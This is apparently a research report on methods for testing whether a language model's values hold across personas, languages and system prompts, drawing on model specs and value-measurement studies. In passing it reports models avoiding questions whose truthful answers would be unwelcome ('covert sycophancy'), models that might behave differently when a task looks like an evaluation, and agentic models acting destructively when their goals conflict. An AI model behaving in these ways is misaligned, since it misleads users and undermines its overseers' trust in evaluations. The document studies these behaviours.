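# Testing whether a language model's values hold across personas, languages and system prompts

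## Values, contexts and which differences count as faults

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People ask these models questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as whether to report a colleague, how frank to be with a sick relative, or what a town should do with a surplus. The answers favour some considerations over others, and which ones they favour can change with the text around the question. Researchers and developers therefore ask a model the same questions under many different prompts and compare the answers. They easily find differences, but need more care to decide which ones are faults.

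Suppose a tester asks the same model four times whether a woman should turn down a promotion abroad to look after her ageing father. The first prompt contains only the question. The second tells the model to answer as a hospice nurse. The third asks the question in Arabic. The fourth adds a relocation company's system prompt, which tells the model to help customers move abroad with confidence. Suppose the model recommends the promotion in the plain and relocation prompts, but recommends staying when it plays the nurse or answers in Arabic.

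Four answers support very few conclusions. A model's output is partly random, so asking the plain question twice may produce two different recommendations. The Arabic wording may emphasize duty more than the English does. The nurse's answer may be the model's guess at what nurses think, and the relocation answer may be mere obedience. If the tester repeats each prompt many times, checks the translation and changes one thing at a time, she can conclude that a feature of the prompt changed the output. She still cannot conclude which answer shows what the model "really" values, because nothing in the outputs identifies one as authentic, and the plain prompt, though a convenient baseline, is just one of the contexts being compared.

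The right behaviour is easier to specify for questions of fact than for questions of value. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, give the example of whether a 20-year-old woman in the United States is old enough to drive. The model should give the same answer whether it plays the woman, talks to her or talks about her. They found no equally obvious expectation for value questions, and declined to say which behaviour would be right.

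### The terms of a test

In this report, a *value* is a consideration or priority that shapes a model's answers to questions that facts alone can't settle. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study from the MATS research programme, uses a similar definition from Huang and colleagues (2025): "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry". Testers infer values from a model's outputs, and the term implies nothing about inner experience.

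A *stated value* is the value a model expresses in answer to a direct question, such as whether family duty matters more than a career. A *revealed value* is the value its choices favour in a concrete dilemma or task, such as the one about the promotion. A model's stated and revealed values can differ, as people's do.

A *persona* is a character or identity that the model is told to adopt. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the *operator*, the company or developer that deploys the model. The *user* is the person who talks to the model, often without seeing the system prompt. OpenAI calls the operator the "developer" and reserves "system message" for text that OpenAI itself inserts. A tester who writes a system prompt for an OpenAI model through its programming interface therefore has only a developer's authority.

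A *context dimension* is a feature of the prompt that a test varies, such as language, and a *level* is one setting of it, such as Arabic. A *cell* is one combination of levels, such as a nurse persona, Arabic and a relocation company's system prompt. In a *sweep*, the tester asks the same value questions in many cells chosen in advance. Sweeps grow quickly. Four personas, three languages and three system prompts make 36 cells, and asking fifty questions ten times in each cell produces 18,000 answers.

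### Where a model's values come from, and why to recheck them

Developers first train a base model only to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. The resulting model is capable but has no consistent character, and it will continue a sermon or a fraudster's pitch equally fluently. Post-training, usually in three stages, turns it into an assistant with a recognisable character.

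In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers give the model example conversations and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more probable. *Preference optimisation* uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the model to keep training from changing the model too much. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a judgment of quality, in which case the judge's values also influence the training.

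A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this process, so comparing checkpoints shows which stage changed what. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compared five checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B, a small model whose makers have released every training stage and all the data. The values in its answers changed most during the fine-tuning that taught it to follow instructions and during DPO. They changed less during an earlier round of fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning. Values related to safety rose in fine-tuning, which included data written for that purpose, and then fell in DPO, although the developers had curated the DPO data as well.

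That result has two limitations. Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could verify, and the researchers suspect this is why it changed the model's values so little. Rewarding answers for tone or helpfulness might have a different effect. Also, in the original question set, a refusal scored highest for some values, so part of the apparent change in values is a change in how often the model refuses.

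Training on a model's own outputs is another reason to test more than once, because a slight preference can reinforce itself over several rounds. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs by design, and developers can also collect and filter a model's answers to train its successor. Suppose the grader slightly prefers answers that put ambition ahead of family duty, and each round raises the share of such answers by two percentage points. After eight rounds, the share has risen by sixteen points. A test that can detect only changes larger than three points would miss the change between neighbouring checkpoints but detect it between the first and the last. Real training may not follow this pattern, since fresh human data can pull a model back and a preference can level off. But testers who keep the earliest checkpoint and compare later ones with it have a chance of noticing a gradual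 shift.

*Value drift* is a change in a model's expressed values between two checkpoints, measured with the same test. Training can also produce *conditional* drift, which appears in some contexts and is absent or much weaker in others.

### What operators and users may change

Whether a difference between test conditions is a fault depends partly on what the developer intended. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents describing how they intend their models to behave.

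OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command, which gives every rule in the document and every instruction in a conversation a level of authority. From the top, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline, an order that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 according to its *Model Release Notes*. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation. OpenAI sets the system rules and may vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers may direct the model within those limits, and users may direct it within the limits that developers leave. Most of the rules that a sweep will test are in the two lowest levels. A user or developer can override a user-level rule only explicitly, but can override a guideline implicitly. In an example from the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, and this overrides the guideline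 against swearing even though the request doesn't mention swearing.

OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red lines, OpenAI's most basic commitments, were unchanged and the chain of command was essentially unchanged. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can alter, with firm limits where people need protection. By the company's account in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries,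 developers direct applications inside them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies less on ranked rules than the Spec does and more on a description of character. Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec has widened this difference. The permissions in the two documents are layered in a similar way. Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators adjust the defaults within them, and users adjust further within what the operator allows. Operators may give Claude another name and personality, confine it to one task, or have it write one-sided arguments for a debating tool, but they may not turn it against its users or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Nobody can override a short list of hard constraints, which includes a ban on helping with weapons capable of mass casualties.

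Both documents describe aims. OpenAI writes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, a caveat that Cornelißen (2026) puts first in discussing the new version in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models adhere to such documents, also describes significant gaps between what developers promise and what their models do. A tester can therefore use the documents to decide what counts as a pass, but can learn very little from them about how many passes to expect. The documents also change. OpenAI revised the Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, so a result scored against one version may need rescoring under the next.

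### Three classes of expected result

With these rules in hand, a tester can sort the expected results before running anything.

Some answers should stay the same across every persona, language and system prompt. Refusing to help with serious harm is the clearest case. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* uses the example of a user who wants help making a bomb, where the safety boundary outranks the request, whoever makes it and however they frame it. Average refusal rates can be misleading here. A model that always refuses in 35 of the 36 cells above and always complies in the last has a serious fault, even though its refusal rate is 97 per cent.

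The model's values should also hold whether or not a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level rule in the new Spec that requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation or an evaluation, unless it has been explicitly told otherwise. A tester can check this by making some test conditions look like an exercise and others like ordinary work.

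Honesty about being an AI belongs in this class too, but the test item needs careful wording. A model that claims to be human does not deceive a user who asked it to play a human detective in a story, but it does deceive a user who sincerely wants to know whether an operator's persona called "Sam" is a person. Anthropic's constitution treats the second case as a fault whatever the operator has written. OpenAI's rules have been looser on paper. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" among the user-level rules, which explicit instructions could override. Honesty is now one of the Spec's five core values, but anyone scoring an OpenAI model on this point should first check the rule's current level.

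Answers may reasonably vary in tone, emphasis and local custom. Advice on what to bring to a dinner can reasonably differ between Japanese and Spanish, as can the order in which an answer to the promotion question discusses career and family. The October 2026 Spec drops most of its detailed rules on style, and Cornelißen reads the change as leaving style more to users' preferences.

This latitude has a limit that matters for tests across languages. Among the red lines in the 2025 Spec, OpenAI commits to ensuring that no customisation, personalisation or localisation in its own consumer products overrides anything above guideline level, except where local law requires it. It also promises users of those products easy access to safety-critical information. An answer there about the signs of an overdose may therefore be warmer in one language than in another, but it must include the instruction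 to call for help in both. OpenAI encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require it, so omitting that instruction under another company's system prompt may not break any published rule, though it would still be worth reporting.

Some answers should vary with context, and a model that never changes them is at fault. When a user asks to be roasted, OpenAI wants that request generally to override the default against abuse, so a model that stays gracious has failed. A user who asks for one side of a political argument should get one side; Constantin notes that under the new Spec the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Sometimes the answer should depend on who is asking, even when the request is the same. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the model should refuse violent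 immersive role-play with them, so a fourteen-year-old and an adult who both ask for it in the same words should get different answers.

A test that asks a model to play a role needs separate scores for whether the model stayed in character and whether it kept its underlying values, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Consistency against pluralism

The published rules leave many questions unsettled, and the promotion question is clearly one of them. It involves no red line, and a person in Cairo and a person in Leeds might reasonably disagree about it. It is therefore an open question whether the model should give them both the same answer.

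People who favour consistency want a model to keep the same stance across languages and roles and vary only the delivery. Anthropic's constitution comes close to this view when it compares Claude to an actor whose own values stay the same from part to part. One argument for consistency is fairness, since two people with the same problem should not get different advice because one of them typed in Arabic. Another is that if a model's stance depends on its context, anyone who controls the context can change the stance. Testers also have a practical reason to want consistency, because they can draw conclusions about untested contexts only if the model's values hold across contexts.

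*Pluralistic alignment* starts from the fact that reasonable people and societies disagree. On this view, a model that gives everybody the same answer imposes some people's values on the rest, most likely the values that dominate its training data. Sorensen and colleagues, who set out much of the vocabulary in 2024, distinguish three forms of pluralism. A model may present the range of reasonable views, take up a particular perspective when steered to it, or give answers that match the spread of opinion in a population. The distinction matters for scoring because pluralism does not always predict variation. A model that presents the range of reasonable views can present the same range in every cell.

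In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) take pluralistic alignment to require that authorised instructions can shift a model's answers predictably, symmetrically and visibly. A model that follows a prompt to the left but resists an equally strong prompt to the right would fail on symmetry. They also warn against reading too much into how far the answers move. Large shifts may be sycophancy, the habit of echoing whatever the user seems to believe, and very small ones may mean only that the model refuses to discuss politics.

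The two camps largely agree about requested roles, since hardly anyone objects to a model arguing a position that the user asked it to argue. They disagree about shifts that nobody requested. Wedgwood and colleagues ask whether speaking a language implies anything about a person's values, and their own design is a reason for caution about assuming that it does. It pairs Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, and English with Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, so a model that adapts to "Arabic speakers" must either blend several publics or pick one. They also cite earlier work in which models gave stereotyped justifications in response to prompts about nationality.

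The study measured two quantities that are useful to both pluralists and defenders of consistency. *Shift* is the distance between a model's answer under some prompt and its answer to the plain English question, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Directional alignment* is how much closer the prompt brought the answer to those that people of the matching language or country gave in the World Values Survey, a large cross-national study of beliefs. It is negative if the answer moved further away. For Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, changing only the language produced an average shift of 0.128 and a directional alignment of −0.034. Some of that shift may be sampling noise, which adds to the measured distance whether it raises or lowers the answer. Taken at face value, the result fails by both standards, because the answers changed without anyone asking them to and, on average, moved away from those of people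 who speak the language. When the prompt told the same model to answer as a person from a given country, the shift was larger, at 0.216, and the alignment was positive, at 0.020. A pluralist could count that as a modest success, and a defender of consistency need not count it as a failure, since the prompt had asked for a role.

The consistency side therefore counts a test as failed when the model's stance reliably differs between cells and nobody with the authority to request that difference has requested it. For pluralists, failures include answers that ignore a legitimate difference, answers that adapt to one by caricature, and steering that works in only one direction. Both sides would fail a model that gave up a firm limit in any cell.

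In the case of the woman with the promotion, neither side objects to the model answering as a nurse, provided the prompt asked for one. The relocation company may ask the model to be optimistic, but the model should not assure her that her father will manage when it has no grounds for thinking so. The two sides disagree about the Arabic answer. A defender of consistency calls it a fault once repeated runs and a checked translation have ruled out chance and mistranslation. A pluralist first wants to know whose opinion it resembles, and whether the model should have asked about her family instead of guessing from her language. Neither company's published rules settle that case, so a tester who calls the Arabic answer a fault has to say which standard it violates.

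## Choosing how to measure a model's values

A tester has to turn answers into something she can count and compare across cells before she can say that an answer violates a standard. The table shows the promotion question in each of the five main kinds of instrument, starting with the one least like ordinary use of a model.

| Instrument | What the model receives | What the tester records |
|---|---|---|
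| Questionnaire | "A grown child's first duty is to ageing parents", with four answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement | A position on the scale |
| Paired outcomes | A: a woman takes a promotion abroad. B: she stays to look after her father. Which is better? | How often the model picks each |
| Dilemma | The woman's circumstances in full, and two possible actions | The action, and the values that support it |
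| Free-form answer | Her message, as a user would write it | A judge model's grade of the reply |
| Task carried out | Two jobs, drafting her acceptance or drafting her refusal, one of which the model must pick and do | The job it picked |

Questionnaires and choices between paired outcomes measure a model's stated values, while dilemmas and tasks measure its revealed values. Free-form answers also measure revealed values when the prompt describes a real problem and doesn't ask for an opinion.

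### Questionnaires written for people

The Political Compass Test has 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and places the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes people by what matters to them and asks respondents to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar they are to each person. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire scores concern for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Questions from the World Values Survey let a tester compare a model's answers with those of people in national samples.

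These instruments take little compute to run. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) put all 57 items of the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, three for each of 19 values, into one prompt. To score a value, they averaged its three ratings and subtracted the average of all the ratings in that conversation. This subtraction, called centring, removes the effect of a general habit of giving high ratings, and psychologists do the same with people.

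A questionnaire that works for people may measure something else in a model. People who rate one value highly tend to rate compatible values highly and opposing ones lower. When Rozen and colleagues tested six models, the answers did not show this pattern under plain instructions, but they did when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who cares about one particular value. A high score for benevolence is therefore weaker evidence about a model's other values than about a person's.

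Fixed answer options also cause problems. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four options. They then tested ten models without that pressure. Five gave at most one valid answer, and the most compliant gave valid answers to about three quarters of the propositions. Most of the invalid answers were not refusals. In a sample of 100 of them, 95 stressed that the model could not hold an opinion, and 63 set out arguments on both sides.

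Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, also moved its position on the Political Compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. When Röttger and colleagues asked for a blog post or an opinion piece instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Röttger and colleagues advised researchers to test in settings that resemble real use and to limit their claims to those settings.

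Later researchers kept the fixed format but checked more carefully that the answers were consistent. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), Ceron, Falk and colleagues took 239 policy statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They checked that the model's stance stayed the same when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the answer labels, and that it reversed when they negated the statement. They counted only statements that passed every check towards the model's position, and larger models passed more often. This filtering suits a study of a model's settled views, but it could be a problem when testing how values change with context. The statements a model answers inconsistently may be the ones on which a persona or system prompt changes its stance most, so discarding them could understate the effect of context.

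*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass because its fixed choices make large comparisons manageable and because earlier work found that models lean the same way on different political tests. The paper treats the results only as positions on that test, the kind of limited claim Röttger and colleagues had asked for.

### From paired choices to utilities

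A model can rate every value on a questionnaire highly, but a choice between two outcomes forces it to favour one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such choices to test whether a model's preferences are consistent with each other. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them.

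1. Show the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and tell it to reply with one letter.
2. Ask again with the outcomes swapped, so that each appears equally often under each label. This is called counterbalancing.
3. Repeat both versions, usually ten times each, and work out the share of answers that favour each outcome.
4. Fit a number to each outcome, its *utility*, so that differences between the numbers reproduce those shares.
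5. Check the fitted utilities against choices left out of the fitting.

Swapping the order of the options helps distinguish a preference from indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by giving the same letter in both orders. Averaging over the two orders counts the $3,000 answers as an even split, whereas a tester who used only one order would have recorded a firm preference for whichever option came first.

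For the fitting they used a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose A's mean utility is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 1. The denominator is √2, or about 1.41, the fraction is about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is 0.76, so the model should pick A 76 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations were 2, the same gap would give only 64 per cent.

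To fit the utilities, a computer adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed shares. The data do not determine the utilities' zero point or unit, because adding ten to every mean leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every mean and standard deviation. A tester who fits utilities separately in two cells must therefore put them on a common scale, or compare the predicted probabilities, before concluding that a value has changed.

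Comparing every pair of outcomes takes many queries, since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues therefore began with a random selection of pairs, then asked mainly about outcomes that had close utilities and few comparisons so far. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) avoid repeated sampling by using the scores a model computes for "A" and "B" before it writes either one. They treat the gap between the two scores as a utility gap. Developers can read these scores from their own checkpoints, but outside testers often don't have access to them.

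The results are the strongest case so far that a model has stable values of its own. The largest models gave cyclic preferences (x over y, y over z and z over x) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples. The larger the model, the better its fitted utilities predicted its remaining choices. Mazeika and colleagues then repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with superficial changes. They translated the questions into six other languages, including Arabic and Chinese, reworded them, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly with one another. GPT-3.5's answers had been much less stable when Röttger and colleagues rephrased the Political Compass.

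The method can also reveal priorities that a direct question misses. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to how GPT-4o's utility grows with the number of lives at stake, and estimated that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The model may deny this preference when asked directly.

None of this rules out shifts between contexts. A correlation across outcomes as different as an asteroid strike and a free kayak can stay high even if outcomes with similar utilities swap ranks, and most dilemmas involve closely matched values. The checks covered two models from 2024 and did not vary the model's role. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular American politicians, the utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. Utilities fitted on one task may also not hold on another.

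### Dilemmas, and the gap between stated and revealed values

A tester can give a model a dilemma and infer its values from the action it picks. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,000 dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16 values drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. In one dilemma, an AI system grading a student's essay for technique notices a coded cry for help about trouble at home. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported it to a human, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Reporting it counts as a win for care over privacy. After thousands of such choices, each value has an Elo rating, the measure used for chess players, which rises with each win and rises more when the opposing value has a high rating.

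Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values mattered more, using every pair and five wordings. They compared these stated rankings with the rankings revealed by the models' actions, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but first when they acted. With only sixteen values, chance could easily produce correlations of this size, so the results show that the stated rankings failed to predict the revealed ones, not that they predicted the reverse. The revealed rankings agreed more closely across settings such as healthcare and education than the stated rankings did across wordings.

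Dilemmas take more work to prepare than questionnaires, because someone has to write them and decide which values each action serves. Chiu and colleagues also had Claude label the values, and had people check the labels on 5 per cent of the dilemmas. The raters mostly agreed with the labels, giving them an average of 4.25 out of 5. But an action often serves several values at once, so a value can score well because of the other values it appears with.

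Another design starts from a principle and changes the circumstances step by step. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions and several concrete versions of each. GPT-4.1 answered that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable. In the concrete versions, it chose to swerve a car into one person to spare five, but not into two. Averaged over all 23 questions, the probability of following the stated principle changed by 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those averages probably overstate the inconsistency, because accepting the sacrifice of one life for five doesn't commit anyone to sacrificing two. One of the general questions is also whether *people* put looks before money when they choose a partner, which is about human behaviour and not the model's values.

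*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on scenarios built from Reddit posts. The values that different models reported were almost identical, far more alike than people's are, but the models' choices often departed from those values.

### What neutral answers and system prompts do to the gap

Forced choices may create part of the gap. Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their analysis because it gave neutral answers to about 84 per cent of the general questions, even when told to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of forced choices by repeating the comparison of 16 values on 24 models, with and without two extra answers, "equal" and "depends".

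Offering the extra answers only in the direct questions brought stated and revealed rankings much closer together. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Offering them in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

Both changes occurred because Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers before ranking the values. When models could give neutral answers, every model did so in at least 48 per cent of the direct comparisons. The stated ranking then used only the pairs on which the model had a definite preference, and those preferences matched its choices fairly well. In the dilemmas, some models answered "depends" so often that almost no answers were left for the ranking. The correlation therefore reflects how many answers remain as well as how well they agree. A tester should report the share of neutral answers in each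 cell as a separate result, since "it depends on what care her father needs" may be the best answer to the promotion question.

System prompts do not reliably close the gap. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as a system prompt and told it to always act on the higher-ranked value. A few small models became slightly more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models. They cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that this kind of prompt improved agreement by about 23 per cent with three values but only 4 per cent with six. A strict ranking of sixteen values may be hard to apply when each action serves several of them.

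### Free-form answers and the models that grade them

Free-form answers are closer to real use than one-letter replies, and they let a model hedge, give reasons or ask a question back. But someone has to read them, and in a large sweep another model, called a judge, usually does. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 sort model-written blog posts and opinion pieces into agreement, disagreement and neither. On 200 answers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, its labels matched theirs 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

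Grading how strongly an answer expresses a value is harder. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a 40-item Portrait Values questionnaire and 1,440 questions in which two of the questionnaire's values conflict. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 6 for how well it fitted a value. A second judge model and three human annotators also scored replies. The scores of every pair of raters correlated between 0.735 and 0.804, so GPT-4o agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other.

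Most values moved in the same direction in nearly all the models. Between the questionnaire and the conflict scenarios, tradition and benevolence rose in all ten models, by averages of 0.78 and 0.64 points. Conformity fell by 0.99 in nine, and universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, fell by 0.53 in eight. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a turn from abstract ideals to practical priorities, but some of it may come from the questions. Tradition and conformity are adjacent in the theory behind the questionnaire and should tend to move together, so their opposite movements may reflect how the scenarios present each value as much as they reflect the models.

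Judges can also make errors, such as marking a gruff character's kind advice as uncaring or scoring a refusal as though it expressed a value. Refusals therefore need a separate category. Agreement with human readers in English doesn't show that a judge is accurate in Arabic, so the tester should hand-label a sample of answers from every language and every persona. She should also hide the cell's settings from the judge where she can, and use the same version of the judge for all checkpoints, because a change in the judge would look like value drift.

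### Tasks the model has to carry out

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that a model answering a dilemma only says what it would choose. They call a preference revealed only if the model has to face the consequences of its choice, which is a stricter definition than the one used here. In their experiments, 20 models from ten providers chose between two tasks and then had to start the one they picked.

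In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They generally picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors, even when the two kinds of task were equally long. In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Nearly all of them most preferred questions written to draw out what models produce when left to write freely, and all 20 tended to avoid requests for recommendations and ethical judgments. In a third, models chose between professional tasks and favoured scientific and technical work over real estate.

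The most useful finding for a test of values is that models avoided questions to which a truthful answer would be unwelcome. The effect averaged 310 Elo points, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about one time in seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids the conversation instead of flattering the user. A questionnaire item about the importance of honesty would probably miss it.

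The experiments also partly support the claim that preferences become more coherent as models improve. More capable models had fewer preference cycles on the questions, but on the professional tasks that trend largely disappeared after the researchers excluded models that strongly favored the first or the second option. Wang and colleagues also report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences as an incentive to work better and found no reliable effect, so a utility function that closely fits a model's choices may have little influence on how well the model works.

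The study cost about $800, partly because the researchers cut off the professional tasks after 300 tokens, which the models could not predict. Its main weakness is that the results are hard to interpret. A model may avoid real-estate tasks because of the subject, the format or something else those tasks share. These choices also don't cover long stretches of independent work. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap between moral judgment and behaviour widens sharply in such work, and that models with good scores on judgment tests can act destructively when their goals conflict.

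### Choosing one stated and one revealed measure

A test across personas, languages and system prompts needs at least one stated measure, which asks the model about its values, and one revealed measure, which infers them from its choices. Both should cover the same values, and they must be usable in every combination of persona, language and system prompt. With a stated measure alone, the tester can't tell whether a persona changes what the model does or only how it describes itself. A changed choice on a revealed measure could reflect either a changed priority or a different reading of the situation, and the tester can't tell which from that measure alone.

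To measure stated values, a good default is to have the model compare pairs of values directly, with each pair shown in both orders and several wordings, and with "equal" and "depends" among the answers. To measure revealed values, dilemmas built on the same values are the easiest to repeat. Free-form answers are closer to real use and worth the extra cost if the tester can check the judge that scores them in every language. Tasks that the model carries out are a useful addition in a few cells but rarely fit all of them.

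An item is usable in a cell if it has a sensible answer there. Many questionnaire items fail this test. When the model is playing a nurse, "How much is this person like you?" becomes a question about nurses, and a relocation company's assistant may reasonably steer a customer away from a proposition about taxes. The tester should first try both measures in the most restrictive system prompt and in the language the model handles worst. If an item makes no sense there, she should replace it in every cell so that the items stay the same across cells. She should not drop an item just because the model often answers "depends".

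The tester should keep the number of values small. Eight values make 28 pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders, five times over, takes 280 answers per cell, or 10,080 across the 36 cells of the earlier example. Asking a hundred dilemmas in the same way takes another 36,000. If the model's stated values shift in Arabic but its revealed values do not, the tester should report the two results separately, because their average would not describe either one accurately.

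## Changing the persona the model plays

Persona is the easiest part of the context to vary, because each new persona takes one sentence of text and no translation. The results are also easy to misread, because a model that answers differently when told to play a nurse may only be following its instructions. A test across personas therefore has to separate the effect of the role from noise, and then determine whether the role changes the model's values or only how it plays the part.

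### Finding and assigning the personas

Many studies take their personas from PersonaHub, a collection of a billion short descriptions that language models generated from web text. A typical entry is "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". The collection includes personas that a tester would not think to invent, but each one combines several features, so it is hard to tell which feature caused a shift in the model's answers.

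Liu, Song and colleagues' *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) built personas from six attributes instead: age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. They sampled 500 combinations and had four models decide who was to blame in 131 real disputes between people who knew each other. Ideology and personality affected the judgments most. This is partly to be expected, since calling a character "authoritarian right" comes much closer to telling the model what to answer than giving an age does.

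A tester can also write personas around the values being measured, as Hyland, Newsham and Prince did in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*. Their prompts shifted GPT-4o-mini's questionnaire scores in the intended directions. A few such personas are worth including in any sweep to check the test itself. If the scores don't move even when the prompt names the value, the test is unlikely to detect subtler effects.

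A tester can assign the persona in the system prompt or in the user's message. Developers give these two places different authority, so the tester should use the same one for every persona.

### Separating the role from the noise

Suppose a model rates an item 4 as a nurse and 2 as a soldier. If it answered only once in each role, the gap may be chance, so a persona sweep needs repeated answers in every role.

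In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested 15 models from six families using 100 persona descriptions from PersonaHub and the 30 scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. In each request, they assigned the model a persona, gave it one item to rate from 0 to 5, and told it to start its answer with the number. They repeated every combination of persona and item ten times, for 30,000 requests per model. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to 0.1, where 0 means it always picks the most probable word.

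For each persona p and item q, the ten answers have a mean, μpq, and a standard deviation, σpq. *Robustness*, R, describes how closely a model repeats itself within a persona:

R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ is the average of σpq over all personas and items

*Susceptibility*, S, describes how far the personas' mean answers lie from each other:

τq = √[(1/N) Σp (μpq − μ̄q)²]

S = the average of τq over all items

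Here N is the number of personas and μ̄q is the mean of their means. Suppose three personas have means of 4, 3 and 2 on one item. Their overall mean is 3, the squared deviations from it are 1, 0 and 1, and the average of those is 0.67, which has a square root of about 0.82. S is the average of 30 such figures.

Too few repeats would inflate S, because noise also pushes the persona means apart. DeepSeek V3, one of the least repeatable models, had an S of 0.70 and a σ̄ of 0.31. With a single answer per persona, its S would have been roughly 0.76, and a tester would have mistaken some of its noise for sensitivity to personas. The most repeatable models' S would not have increased.

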